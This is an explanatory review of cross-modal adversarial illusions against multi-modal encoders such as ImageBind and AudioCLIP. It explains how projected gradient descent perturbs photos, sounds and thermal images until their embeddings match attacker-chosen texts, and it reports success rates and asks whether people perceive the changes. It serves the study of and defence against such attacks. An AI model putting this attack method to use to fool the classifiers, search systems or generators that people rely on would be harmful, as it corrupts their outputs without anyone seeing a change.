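# Cross-modal adversarial illusions in multi-modal embeddings

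## What is a multi-modal embedding, and what is an adversarial illusion?

A multi-modal embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, such as a photograph, a sound recording or a sentence, so that software can compare it with inputs of other kinds. A trained neural network called an encoder produces the list. Engineers train encoders for several kinds of input to give similar numbers for related meanings, so a photo of a dog, the word "dog" and a recording of barking should all have similar embeddings. An adversarial illusion is an image or sound that an attacker has altered slightly so that its embedding is close to that of something unrelated the attacker chose, such as a sentence. A person still perceives the image or sound as before. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term, and most of the measurements in this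 field derive from that work.

### Encoders, embeddings and cosine similarity

A modality is a kind of input, such as text, images, sound, video or thermal images. Each modality usually has its own encoder, because a sentence and a sound wave need different processing. All the encoders produce vectors of the same length, typically several hundred or about a thousand numbers, so the vectors can serve as coordinates in one shared embedding space.

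The usual measure of closeness in that space is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator divides out their lengths, so only direction matters. Two vectors in the same direction score 1, and perpendicular ones score 0.

Suppose each embedding has only three numbers. An image encoder turns a photo of a dog into (2, 1, 2), and a text encoder turns three labels into vectors. All four vectors have length 3, so the denominator of the cosine similarity between any two of them is 9.

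| Label | Embedding | Products with the photo, added up | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | (1, 2, 2) | 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 | 0.89 |
| "cat" | (2, 2, −1) | 4 + 2 − 2 = 4 | 0.44 |
| "car" | (−2, 2, 1) | −4 + 2 + 2 = 0 | 0 |

A program that picks the closest label outputs "dog". This is called zero-shot classification because nobody trained a classifier on these three labels. Adding a fourth label only requires encoding one more piece of text.

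Real similarities are much lower than those in the table. Zhang and colleagues measured similarities in ImageBind, an encoder from Meta. The average was 0.29 between 100 photos and their correct labels, and 0.09 between the photos and randomly assigned labels. ImageBind still ranked the correct label first for 67% of the photos, because classification depends only on which label is closest.

### How training brings modalities together

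Most of these encoders use a method that became widely known through CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images with accompanying text to predict which caption belongs to which image.

In each training step the computer takes a batch of N image–caption pairs, encodes everything, and computes the similarity of every image with every caption. That gives N² values. N of them belong to true pairs and the other N² − N to false ones, so a batch of four pairs has four true matches and twelve false ones. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the true similarities and lower the false ones, hence the name contrastive training. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, give the quantity that training minimises, here in the direction from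 images to captions:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log ( exp(xᵢ · yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ · yⱼ / τ) )

Here xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th image and yᵢ is the embedding of its caption. Both are scaled to length 1, so xᵢ · yᵢ is their cosine similarity. The fraction is the true caption's share of the total weight of all captions in the batch. As it approaches 1, the loss approaches 0. A second term does the same from captions to images. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the weights. In CLIP it ended at 1/100, so a caption whose similarity to the image is 0.1 higher than another's gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight. The loss can therefore be near zero even when the true pair's similarity is far below 1, as long as the other captions' similarities are clearly lower.

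CLIP covers two modalities, text and images. In *AudioCLIP*, Guzhov, Raue and colleagues (2021) added a sound encoder. They first trained it while holding CLIP's two encoders fixed, then trained all three together on AudioSet, a collection of about 1.8 million short YouTube clips in 527 categories. For each clip, they used the sound, a frame of the video and the category names. The loss had a term for each pair of modalities (text with image, text with sound, and image with sound).

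*ImageBind* (Girdhar, El-Nouby and colleagues, 2023) covers six modalities: images (including video), text, sound, depth maps, thermal images and motion-sensor readings. Data that contain all six at once hardly exist, so it pairs each of the other five only with images or video frames. For example, it pairs sound with the video it came from, and thermal images with ordinary photos of the same scene. It takes its image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and keeps them fixed throughout training.

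ImageBind's training included no sounds paired with text, yet sounds and texts with matching meanings ended up near each other, apparently because both had moved towards the same images. Geometry alone does not guarantee this, since two vectors can each have a similarity of 0.3 with a third and still point away from each other. The experimental evidence for it is fairly strong. On a standard test with 50 kinds of everyday sound, ImageBind chose the right text label 66.9% of the time, compared with 2.75% for guessing. AudioCLIP, which had trained on sounds with text labels, reached 68.6%.

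Girdhar and colleagues call such a match between modalities that were never paired in training *emergent*. Zhang and colleagues use the same word, but one passage in their paper describes images and sounds as the unpaired modalities. That is wrong for these two encoders, which were both trained on sounds together with video frames. The emergent pairing in ImageBind is sound with text.

"Alignment" in this literature is a measurement, and has nothing to do with aligning AI systems with human values. For a dataset D of pairs (x, y) from two modalities, it is the average cosine similarity of their embeddings:

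align(D) = (1/|D|) Σ cos(θ(x), θ′(y))

where θ and θ′ are the encoders of the two modalities. If the pairs really do match in meaning, Zhang and colleagues call the result organic alignment, whether it came from training pairs or emerged. If an attacker has produced the match between unrelated things, they call it adversarial alignment. Organic alignment varies a good deal with the material. In ImageBind they measured 0.11 for AudioSet sounds with their category labels and 0.21 for another set of sounds with full captions, both below the 0.29 for photos.

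A photo and its caption are supposed to lie close together, but CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy two separate regions of the space. Liang and colleagues named this the modality gap. They measured it on 5,000 image–caption pairs as the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. In CLIP, where every embedding lies on a sphere of radius 1, the distance was 0.82. They found similar gaps in models for video, medical images and protein sequences. The cause is in dispute. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists explanations that include the random starting state of the encoders, the contrastive loss itself and flaws in the training data. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still describes the gap as common in encoders of CLIP's type.

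### From embedding to application

Software that uses an encoder generally works in two stages. First the encoder θ turns the input x into an embedding, e = θ(x). Then an application φ, also called a downstream task, turns the embedding into a result, y = φ(e). The application might be the label-picking procedure above or a search engine that returns the stored item closest to a query. It might also be a generative model, such as BindDiffusion, which produces pictures from ImageBind embeddings, or PandaGPT, a language model that answers questions about those embeddings.

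This division lets developers avoid the expense of training an encoder. Many take an existing one, either a free download or a paid online service such as Amazon's Titan, and build only the second stage. A picture generator that accepts embeddings of photos can also accept embeddings of sounds, often without further training. But the second stage receives only e, so it can't check a misleading e against the original image or recording.

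### Perturbations, targets and the attacker's access

Small, carefully computed changes to an image can completely change the output of a neural network that processes it. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation, written δ, and the altered version of an input x is x + δ. To keep the change inconspicuous, researchers set a perturbation bound ε, the most that any single value in the input may change. Each pixel in a digital colour image has three colour values from 0 to 255. With ε = 16/255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. The bound does not limit how many values change, so a perturbation can alter all 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

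Zhang and colleagues tested images with bounds from 1/255 to 32/255 and treated 16/255 as standard. For sound, they set a similar bound on changes to the encoder's input values. In both cases, they used ε as a proxy for whether people would notice the change. Their printed examples look much like the originals, but they report no tests with human viewers or listeners. It is therefore reasonable to assume that inputs seem unchanged to people when the bound is small, but this is less certain for the largest bounds.

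Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way. A targeted attack has to produce a specific output the attacker chose beforehand, which is harder but usually more useful. Adversarial illusions are targeted, and the target is an item in a different modality.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a painting of an apple by the Belgian surrealist René Magritte, on which he wrote that it is not an apple. They perturbed an image of the painting until its embedding lay close to that of a remark by Magritte, "Everything we see hides another thing." The picture still looked like the painted apple, but the image generator and the language model at the second stage produced output as if the input had been the remark. The shared embedding space made it possible to target the sentence itself. An attacker who could only imitate other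 images would have had no clear target, because no obvious photograph corresponds to that sentence.

How an attacker finds the perturbation depends on how much access the attacker has to the encoder, and Zhang and colleagues distinguish four situations:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the encoder's parameters and can calculate how each pixel or sound value affects the embedding.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker lacks the target encoder, builds the illusion on an available substitute (a surrogate) and relies on it to work on the target as well.
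- In a query-based attack, the attacker can only submit inputs to the target encoder and read the embeddings it returns.
- A hybrid attack starts from an illusion built on surrogates and then improves it with queries to the target.

None of the four requires knowledge of the downstream task.

### Where the idea came from

Tingwei Zhang, Rishi Jha, Eugene Bagdasaryan and Vitaly Shmatikov released their paper as a preprint in August 2023. They presented it a year later at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading computer security conference, where it won a Distinguished Paper Award. In UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian Wins Distinguished Paper Award at 2024 USENIX Security Symposium*, Bagdasaryan recalled that Shmatikov suggested the link to Magritte, whose art showed how images and texts could contradict each other.

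Many of the ideas behind adversarial illusions are older. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) reviews a 2015 method by Sabour and colleagues, which alters an image so that its values in a network's inner layers resemble those of a different image. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) generalised this to any chosen set of inner values. Both attacks were targeted and steered internal representations instead of final labels, but they stayed within one modality because the networks they attacked processed only images.

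About a week after the release of CLIP, a model that links images to text, Fort's *Adversarial examples for the OpenAI CLIP in its zero-shot classification regime* showed that images could be altered to match chosen text labels, typically in fewer than 100 steps. The altered images also matched other descriptions with a similar meaning. The demonstration covered only zero-shot classification.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, removed the restriction to one task. They computed a single perturbation that an attacker can add to many different images without knowing what application will use the encoder. Across 14 encoders, 57% to 94% of the altered images from one standard photo collection were misclassified. But the attack worked only on images and was untargeted, meaning that it pushed embeddings away from where they belonged without controlling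 where they ended up. Zhang and colleagues note the same lack of control in other attacks that increase the contrastive loss.

The closest predecessor came out three months before the illusions paper and already included a targeted attack across modalities. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) perturbed images so that their CLIP embeddings approached those of randomly chosen sentences. In one version of CLIP, the altered images reached an average similarity of 0.57 with those sentences, compared with 0.31 for images generated from the same sentences and 0.14 for unaltered, unrelated photos. Zhao and colleagues used the attack as a step towards a different goal, which was to get chatbots that accept images to give answers chosen by the attacker.

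That narrows what was new in 2023, but much still was. Zhang and colleagues extended the attack to sound and thermal images and to pairings that had only emerged in training. They also treated the embedding itself as the target, and tested the same kind of illusion against classification, search, image generation and text generation. They object to the earlier work on the grounds that a high similarity score does not by itself prove that an application will go wrong. The point is valid in general, but somewhat unfair to Zhao and colleagues, who did test the responses of several chatbots.

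This early work used encoders that date from 2021 to 2023. The term "adversarial illusion" is still in use, and researchers still use ImageBind as a test case. *Breaking the Illusion* (Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues, 2025), a project of Lund University and Google DeepMind, uses it in experiments on removing illusions from an input before the application acts on it.

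## How is an image or sound moved towards a target in another modality?

An attacker with full access to an encoder can treat the task as a minimisation problem. The attacker picks an input x, such as a photo, and a target y in another modality, such as a sentence. The unknown is the perturbation δ. Zhang and colleagues look for the δ that minimises

L(δ) = 1 − cos(θ(x + δ), θ′(y)), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

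Here θ is the input's encoder and θ′ is the target's. L is 1 when the two embeddings are perpendicular and 0 when they have the same direction. The attack encodes the target only once, at the start, and uses the result as a fixed list of numbers. The rest of the calculation is the same whether that list came from a sentence, a sound or a thermal image, so the attack needs no special method for crossing modalities.

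### Why cosine similarity

The attack uses cosine similarity rather than the dot product, even though ImageBind and AudioCLIP both use dot products in training. A dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, and Zhang and colleagues point out that ImageBind scales the embeddings of some modalities differently, for example those of sound and text. An attack that maximised the dot product could raise its score by making the input's embedding longer. In the three-number example from the previous section, the photo (2, 1, 2) and the label "cat" (2, 2, −1) have a dot product of 4. If the photo's embedding doubled to (4, 2, 4), the dot product would double to 8, but the cosine similarity would stay at 0.44 and "cat" would rank no higher among the labels.

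Calculus gives the same answer. Write e for the input's embedding, ê for e scaled to length 1, t̂ for the target's embedding scaled to length 1, and c for their cosine similarity. The direction in which e should move to raise c fastest is

(t̂ − c ê) / ‖e‖

Subtracting c ê removes the part of the target that points along e. What remains is perpendicular to e, so a small step in that direction turns the embedding towards the target and barely changes its length.

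*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* (2024) gives some experimental support for ignoring length. It describes a related attack called CrossFire, in which an image generator first turns the target sentence into a picture, and the attack then moves the input towards the embedding of that picture. CrossFire scales the two embeddings to length 1 and minimises the squared distance between them. That distance equals 2 − 2c, where c is their cosine similarity, so it ranks perturbations exactly as cosine similarity does. Without the scaling, the share of ImageNet photos that produced the attacker's chosen content in generated text fell from 72% to 66% at a bound of 4/255. This loss is modest, and it comes from an attack within one modality, where differences in scale should matter less.

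### Projected gradient descent

No formula gives the best δ directly, because an encoder is a long chain of nonlinear operations. Zhang and colleagues use a standard method called projected gradient descent, which improves δ in small steps. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the gradient of L, which lists how much L would change if each value in the input rose slightly.
2. Move every value by a small fixed amount λ in whichever direction reduces L.
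3. Clip any value that has left the permitted range back to the edge of that range. This is the "projection".

In symbols, one step is

δ ← clip(δ − λ · sign(∇L(δ)), −ε, ε)

The computer finds the gradient by working backwards through the encoder, layer by layer, as it does in training. Training uses the gradient to adjust the encoder's parameters, while the attack uses it to adjust the input. The attacker still needs to know the parameters.

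In the earlier example, a bound of 16/255 keeps a red value of 120 between 104 and 136. If each step changes the value by 4 and its gradient is negative, meaning that a higher value would reduce L, the first step raises it to 124. If the sign stays the same, later steps raise it to 128, 132 and 136. The next step would give 140, but clipping returns it to 136. If the sign then changes because other pixels have changed, the value moves back down to 132. A red value that started at 250 could go no higher than 255, the maximum in the picture format.

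A small change to one input value has almost no effect on the embedding. But the method changes every value at once, each in the direction that raises the similarity to the target. Suppose that moving a value by 1/255 raised the similarity by one millionth on average. The 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would together raise it by about 0.15, which is half the average similarity between a photo and its correct label in ImageBind. This sum is only an approximation because the effect of each pixel depends on the others, so the method recomputes the gradient after every step.

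As the embedding turns, the ranking of the labels changes. Suppose that the attacker wants the dog photo in the earlier example to come out as "car":

| Stage | Photo's embedding | "dog" | "cat" | "car" | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (2, 1, 2) | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0 | "dog" |
| Partway | (0, 2, 2) | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.71 | "dog" |
| Later | (−1, 2, 2) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.89 | "car" |

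Partway through, the similarity to "car" has risen from 0 to 0.71, but the output is still "dog". The photo has also moved slightly closer to "dog", which happens to lie near its path. Although alignment with "car" rises gradually, the output changes suddenly, when the similarity to "car" exceeds the similarity to "dog". At that point the photo is still fairly similar to "dog".

### Photos

Zhang and colleagues tested the white-box attack on ImageBind and AudioCLIP. They drew 100 random items from each of four datasets: ImageNet (photos labelled with what they show), AudioSet (sounds with category labels), AudioCaps (sounds with full captions) and LLVIP (street scenes in ordinary and thermal images). They shuffled the targets, so the attack had to move each input towards a randomly assigned one. This is harder than causing any error at all, and the random assignment prevents the experimenters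 from picking easy pairs. They used AudioCaps to test retrieval and the other three datasets to test classification.

For ImageNet, each label was put into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog" before being encoded. An attack counted as successful if the target label ranked first.

| Photos and labels compared | ImageBind: target label first | ImageBind: alignment | AudioCLIP: target label first | AudioCLIP: alignment |
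|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 67% | 0.29 | 27% | 0.14 |
| Unaltered, random target | 0% | 0.09 | 1% | 0.07 |
| Altered, 1/255 | 93% | 0.57 | 90% | 0.36 |
| Altered, 4/255 | 100% | 0.87 | 100% | 0.65 |
| Altered, 8/255 | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.73 |
| Altered, 16/255 | 100% | 0.96 | 100% | 0.78 |
| Altered, 32/255 | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 0.81 |

(In the first row, the "target" is the correct label.)

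At a bound of 1/255, a red value of 120 can change only to 119 or 121, yet the attack succeeded on at least 90% of photos with both encoders. It also raised alignment to twice the organic level or slightly more. The altered photos matched their false labels more reliably than genuine photos matched their true ones (90% against 27% for AudioCLIP). Larger bounds raised alignment further, but success had already reached 100% at 4/255. Because the test used only 100 photos, the true success rate there could still be about 97%.

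These results come from runs of 7,500 steps. Zhang and colleagues note in their instructions for reproducing the work that fewer than 50 steps are enough to fool most models. They give the photo experiment's computing time as 32 hours, and they ran each white-box attack on a single gaming graphics card. If the 32 hours cover both encoders and all five bounds, each illusion took about two minutes. The extra steps mainly improve alignment. In a separate test with 200 steps at 16/255, they again had 100% success on both encoders, but the alignment was only 0.77 in ImageBind and 0.50 in AudioCLIP.

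That probably explains why Akbarian and colleagues later measured an average similarity of 0.72 between the illusions the original team had released for ImageBind and their targets, well below the 0.96 in the table. The released images may well come from a short run.

*Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* provides a more direct check because it reran the illusion attack as a baseline for CrossFire. The test used ImageBind, 100 ImageNet photos, 3,000 steps and a single target, "A huge tiger". Alignment was 0.55 at 1/255 and 0.93 at 16/255, close to the original 0.57 and 0.96. At 4/255 it was noticeably lower than the original (0.72 against 0.87), but the general pattern held, including on three other image datasets.

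The attack also works on encoders other than ImageBind. A separate team, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tested it on ImageBind, LanguageBind and One-PEACE, with a bound of 8/255 and 100 steps, in *Improving Generalizability and Undetectability for Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Pre-trained Models*. They assumed that the attacker knows the target category but not the exact phrase that the application uses for it, so an image altered to match "A photo of an elephant" may have to match "A huge elephant". On ImageNet, the attack succeeded 77% of the time on ImageBind, 95% on LanguageBind and 90% on One-PEACE.

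The drop for ImageBind follows from the objective, which aims at one exact embedding and gives no credit for being near similar phrases. The 2025 team replaced the single target with an average over several:

L(δ) = 1 − (1/n) Σⱼ cos(θ(x + δ), θ′(yⱼ))

With ten phrasings, success on ImageBind rose from 77% to 94%. The 100% success rate in the original experiment therefore applies to an attacker who knows the label's wording. The attack is weaker without that knowledge, but only slightly so for classification, where the likely phrasings are similar.

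### Sounds

The method is the same for sound, but the two encoders receive sound in different forms. ImageBind takes a spectrogram, a chart of how loud each band of frequencies is at each moment, and the attack alters the loudness values as it would alter pixels. AudioCLIP takes the waveform, the sequence of air-pressure readings that makes up a digital recording. Zhang and colleagues used the same five numerical bounds for both, with AudioSet's category labels as targets:

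| Sounds and labels compared | ImageBind: target label first | ImageBind: alignment | AudioCLIP: target label first | AudioCLIP: alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 23% | 0.11 | not reported | not reported |
| Unaltered, random target | 1% | 0.01 | 0% | 0.05 |
| Altered, 0.005 | 13% | 0.11 | 93% | 0.34 |
| Altered, 0.01 | 67% | 0.28 | 98% | 0.36 |
| Altered, 0.05 | 100% | 0.78 | 99% | 0.40 |
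| Altered, 0.1 | 100% | 0.87 | 99% | 0.41 |
| Altered, 0.5 | 100% | 0.91 | 99% | 0.41 |

At the smallest bound, the attack succeeded on 93% of sounds with AudioCLIP and 13% with ImageBind. These rates are not a fair comparison of the models' robustness, because a change of 0.005 in a loudness value is not equivalent to a change of 0.005 in a pressure reading. The difference in input format most likely explains the gap. Loudness in a spectrogram is on a logarithmic scale, so a small addition to the waveform can change the spectrogram a great deal where the recording is quiet. Zhang and colleagues describe the two formats but do not test how much of the gap they account for. AudioCLIP's training on sounds with text labels could also contribute.

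ImageBind's first two altered rows again show that similar alignment can come with different success rates. At 0.005, the altered sounds were on average as close to their false labels as genuine sounds are to their true ones (0.11 in both cases), but they ranked first less often, 13% of the time against 23%.

AudioCLIP showed the opposite pattern, with its alignment rising only from 0.34 to 0.41 when the bound increased a hundredfold, from 0.005 to 0.5. Zhang and colleagues give no reason for this ceiling, and the later rerun in *Adversarial Attacks to Multi-Modal Models* did not show one. On AudioCaps, AudioCLIP's original alignment also levelled off, at 0.49, but the rerun reached 0.94 at the largest bound. At 0.005, the rerun's alignment was lower than the original, at 0.19 compared with 0.41. The rerun's AudioCLIP figures are also almost identical to its ImageBind figures at every bound,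 which is surprising because the two encoders take different kinds of input. AudioCLIP's alignment values for sound are best treated as uncertain until someone resolves this.

For ImageBind, the two sources agree more closely. On AudioSet, the rerun found an alignment of 0.29 at a bound of 0.01 and 0.95 at a bound of 0.5, compared with 0.28 and 0.91 in the original. The 2025 team reports 100% success in classifying altered sounds at a bound of 0.01 on a different dataset, XmediaNet. Success at small bounds evidently depends heavily on the recordings and labels.

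The ImageBind rates in the table are for altered spectrograms. An attacker who had to deliver a sound file would need to convert the spectrogram back into a waveform. This conversion is inexact, so the rates may not hold for the resulting audio.

### Thermal images

For thermal images, Zhang and colleagues cut pedestrians and random patches of background out of the LLVIP street scenes and used two labels, "Person" and "Street". The target was always the wrong label. Only ImageBind handles thermal images, so there is no second encoder to compare it with.

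| Thermal images and labels compared | Target label first | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, correct label | 68% | 0.08 |
| Unaltered, wrong label | 32% | 0.05 |
| Altered, 1/255 | 39% | 0.07 |
| Altered, 4/255 | 87% | 0.17 |
| Altered, 8/255 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Altered, 16/255 | 100% | 0.42 |
| Altered, 32/255 | 100% | 0.56 |

ImageBind already mislabelled 32% of the unaltered images, so the 39% at a bound of 1/255 is only a small effect. From 8/255 onwards, it labelled every person "Street" and every patch of street "Person". Alignment stayed far below the level for ordinary photos. At 16/255, it was 0.42, compared with 0.96 for photos. The attack could still succeed every time because the target label only had to outscore one other label, and genuine matches have very low alignment in this modality (0.08).

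Zhang and colleagues offer two conjectures about the low alignment. One is that thermal images start further from their targets, at 0.05 instead of 0.09, which might indicate that they are less susceptible. This is not very convincing. The initial difference of 0.04 is small compared with the final difference of more than 0.5, and sounds in ImageBind start at 0.01 but reach 0.91, although their bounds are not comparable with those for images.

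The other conjecture is that the attacker has a third as many values to alter in a thermal image, which has one channel instead of a colour image's three. This is more plausible, because the effect of a perturbation is roughly the sum of many small contributions. A simple test would be to attack ordinary photos while changing the red, green and blue values of each pixel by the same amount. If alignment fell to the level seen with thermal images, the number of channels would explain most of the gap. Zhang and colleagues do not report such a test.

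### Would people notice?

Papers on adversarial illusions often call the perturbations "imperceptible", although Zhang and colleagues relied on the numerical bound and tested no viewers or listeners.

When discussing possible defences, they show one image with changes of more than 0.3 of the full range that still looks much like the original, and another with changes of less than 0.3 that looks like something else. They conclude that no single bound separates changes that preserve an image's meaning from changes that alter it. This also weakens their own bound as evidence that people would miss an illusion. *RAID* (2025), a collection of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, does not describe its perturbations as imperceptible. On a common measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, its images averaged 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255.

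The largest test of whether people notice image changes made by other adversarial attacks is by Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*. They showed 330 people bird photos, some unaltered and some with perturbations of up to 8/255, and asked whether each had been altered. Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they spotted most of the altered photos at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255, which is half the standard bound in the illusion experiments.

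*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) showed 26 volunteers original and altered face photos side by side and asked them which was altered, or whether the two were the same. They were wrong 65% of the time at 4/255, about the same as guessing among the three answers. The error rate fell to 39% at 8/255 and 12% at 16/255.

Visibility also depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) matches images to other images in the embedding spaces of CLIP-type encoders. At a bound of 16/255, the average change varied by method from about 3% to 6% of the full range. People flagged 42% of one method's images at that bound and 84% of another's in a second test.

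These tests probably overstate how much people would notice in daily life, because the participants knew that some images were altered and were looking for signs of it. People can also notice faint noise and still recognize the original content, so the illusion works on anyone who doesn't question the noise. Sometimes, however, small changes do alter what people see. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes changes within 8/255 that made a house look like a road and the sea look like mountains to a lecture audience choosing from a short list. This was an informal demonstration against an unusually robust classifier. An image altered in that way would not be an illusion, since people and software would identify the same new content.

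For photos, the main white-box result does not depend on the disputed bounds, because the attack succeeds at least 90% of the time at 1/255, where the evidence suggests that people cannot see the change. The case for thermal images is weaker, because the attack becomes fully reliable only at 8/255 and none of these tests used thermal images.

There is much less evidence on whether people notice changes to sound. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) shaped its perturbations to hide beneath louder parts of the speech, but 83% of listeners still heard noise in the altered recordings, compared with 6% for clean ones. *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) recruited 200 volunteers, but in its main comparison they judged which of two altered clips sounded more like the original,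 which does not show how many alterations would go unnoticed. The illusion experiments did not shape their changes to hide beneath louder sounds. If AudioCLIP's waveforms run from −1 to 1, as is usual for digital audio, a bound of 0.5 permits noise at half the maximum amplitude, which would be obvious. A bound of 0.005 permits noise a hundred times weaker, and whether listeners would hear it depends on how loud the recording is.

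## Why can an altered input lie closer to the target than a genuine match does?

In ImageBind, altered photos can reach an average similarity of 0.96 with unrelated labels, while genuine photos average 0.29 with their own. The attack gets so close mainly because it can adjust so many values in an image, and experiments on these encoders support this explanation fairly well. Genuine matches stay farther apart at least partly because training does little to bring them closer. Researchers have proposed two other causes, the modality gap and patterns in images that people do not perceive. The evidence that these cause illusions is weaker, since most of the tests used image classifiers or random noise.

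### Many small changes add up

In 2015, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly over short distances. In a linear model, every input value has a fixed weight, and changing the value alters the score by the change times the weight. Suppose that an image has 150,528 values with weights of 0.0005 on average, ignoring sign. An attacker who moves every value by 1/255 in the helpful direction shifts the score by

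150,528 × (1/255) × 0.0005 ≈ 0.295

That is as large as the average similarity between a photo and its correct label.

Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions have random signs and mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the typical shift is √150,528 × (1/255) × 0.0005, or about 0.0008, nearly 400 times smaller than the shift from an attack. An encoder can therefore work well on grainy photos and still fail under attack.

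The example is realistic for very small perturbations. At a bound of 1/255, the attack on ImageBind raised average alignment by 0.48, which would require an average weight of about 0.0008 in a linear model. At 4/255, the same model would predict a rise of 1.9, which is impossible because cosine similarity cannot exceed 1.

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) supports this explanation with a proof that the vulnerability of common networks before training grows with the square root of the number of input values. The growth is slower than the simple sum suggests because networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights. In the paper's experiments, vulnerability also closely followed the average size of the gradient.

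A large shift in one score does not fully explain a similarity of 0.96. The embedding has to point in almost the same direction as the target, so nearly all of its numbers must be in the right proportion. ImageBind's embeddings have 1,024 numbers, so the attacker has 147 input values to adjust for each one. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) proposes that an attack's success depends on this ratio of inputs to outputs, although its experiments concern the internal values of language models.

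Experiments on ImageBind give more direct evidence. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) altered photos to match 992 short texts, and ImageBind assigned every altered photo to the intended text. The largest change to any pixel value in a photo averaged between 3% and 9% of the full range, depending on the set of texts. The paper describes the encoder as approximately linear within small regions, which fits Goodfellow's explanation.

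A linear model explains the results for thermal images less well. Thermal images have a third as many values as photos, so with similar weights the attack should be a third as strong. But at 1/255, Zhang and colleagues raised the alignment of thermal images by only 0.015, about 1/33 of the increase for photos. The thermal encoder must also be much less sensitive to each value, and the number of channels does not explain why.

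### Patterns that people do not perceive

The linear sum does not explain why an encoder gives weight to such faint patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that the patterns are useful. Photos contain regularities that predict the label well, but people do not perceive them and small changes destroy them. Training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. In one experiment, they altered images so that a network assigned them wrong labels, then trained a new network on the altered images with those labels. The new network could classify unaltered images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained real information about the classes.

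It is unclear how well this applies to contrastive encoders. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) built images using only these imperceptible patterns, taken from an ordinary classifier. Contrastive encoders trained on these images reached 43% of their usual accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, and 7% on the harder Tiny-ImageNet. With images built from an attack-resistant classifier, the figures were 79% and 78%. Li and colleagues conclude that the imperceptible patterns are shortcuts specific to one training method. However, contrastive encoders may learn shortcuts of their own, which this experiment would have missed.

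A more recent proposal is that the patterns overlap. A network usually represents more features than it has dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so strengthening one feature also strengthens others slightly. An attacker could push many unrelated features a little and gain some similarity to the target from each. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples and uses it to reinterpret the 2019 result. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which includes tests on image classifiers, finds that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. The idea is plausible for targets in another modality, but there it is a conjecture.

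Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tested how varied the images are that CLIP matches strongly with a given text. They started with many images of random noise and adjusted each one until its similarity to a prompt such as "a photo of a bedroom" reached 0.6. The resulting images varied in more than 135,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, compared with about 20 for natural photos. If the matching images extend in almost every direction, one of them probably lies close to any given photo. A prompt of random letters gave the same result, so the target text does not have to be meaningful.

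Every search began from fresh noise, so the high number for CLIP partly reflects the variety of the starting images. That variety can't fully explain the number, because the same procedure found only about 250 of 3,072 directions for the most robust classifiers. Across 18 classifiers, those with fewer directions were generally harder to fool. This is a correlation, and it comes from attacks on classifiers with fixed labels.

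### Genuine matches only have to rank first

The contrastive loss can explain why a genuine photo and its caption have a similarity of only about 0.3. Suppose that a photo has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of 999 others. At CLIP's final temperature of 1/100, each wrong caption has e⁻²⁰ times the weight of the right one, or about two billionths. The loss for this photo is then about 0.000002, so raising the correct similarity to 0.96 would reduce it by a negligible amount.

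*Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three points from each modality in a plane. Once each point's partner was clearly its nearest neighbour in the other modality, the loss and its gradient were both close to zero, so almost nothing pulled the partners closer together.

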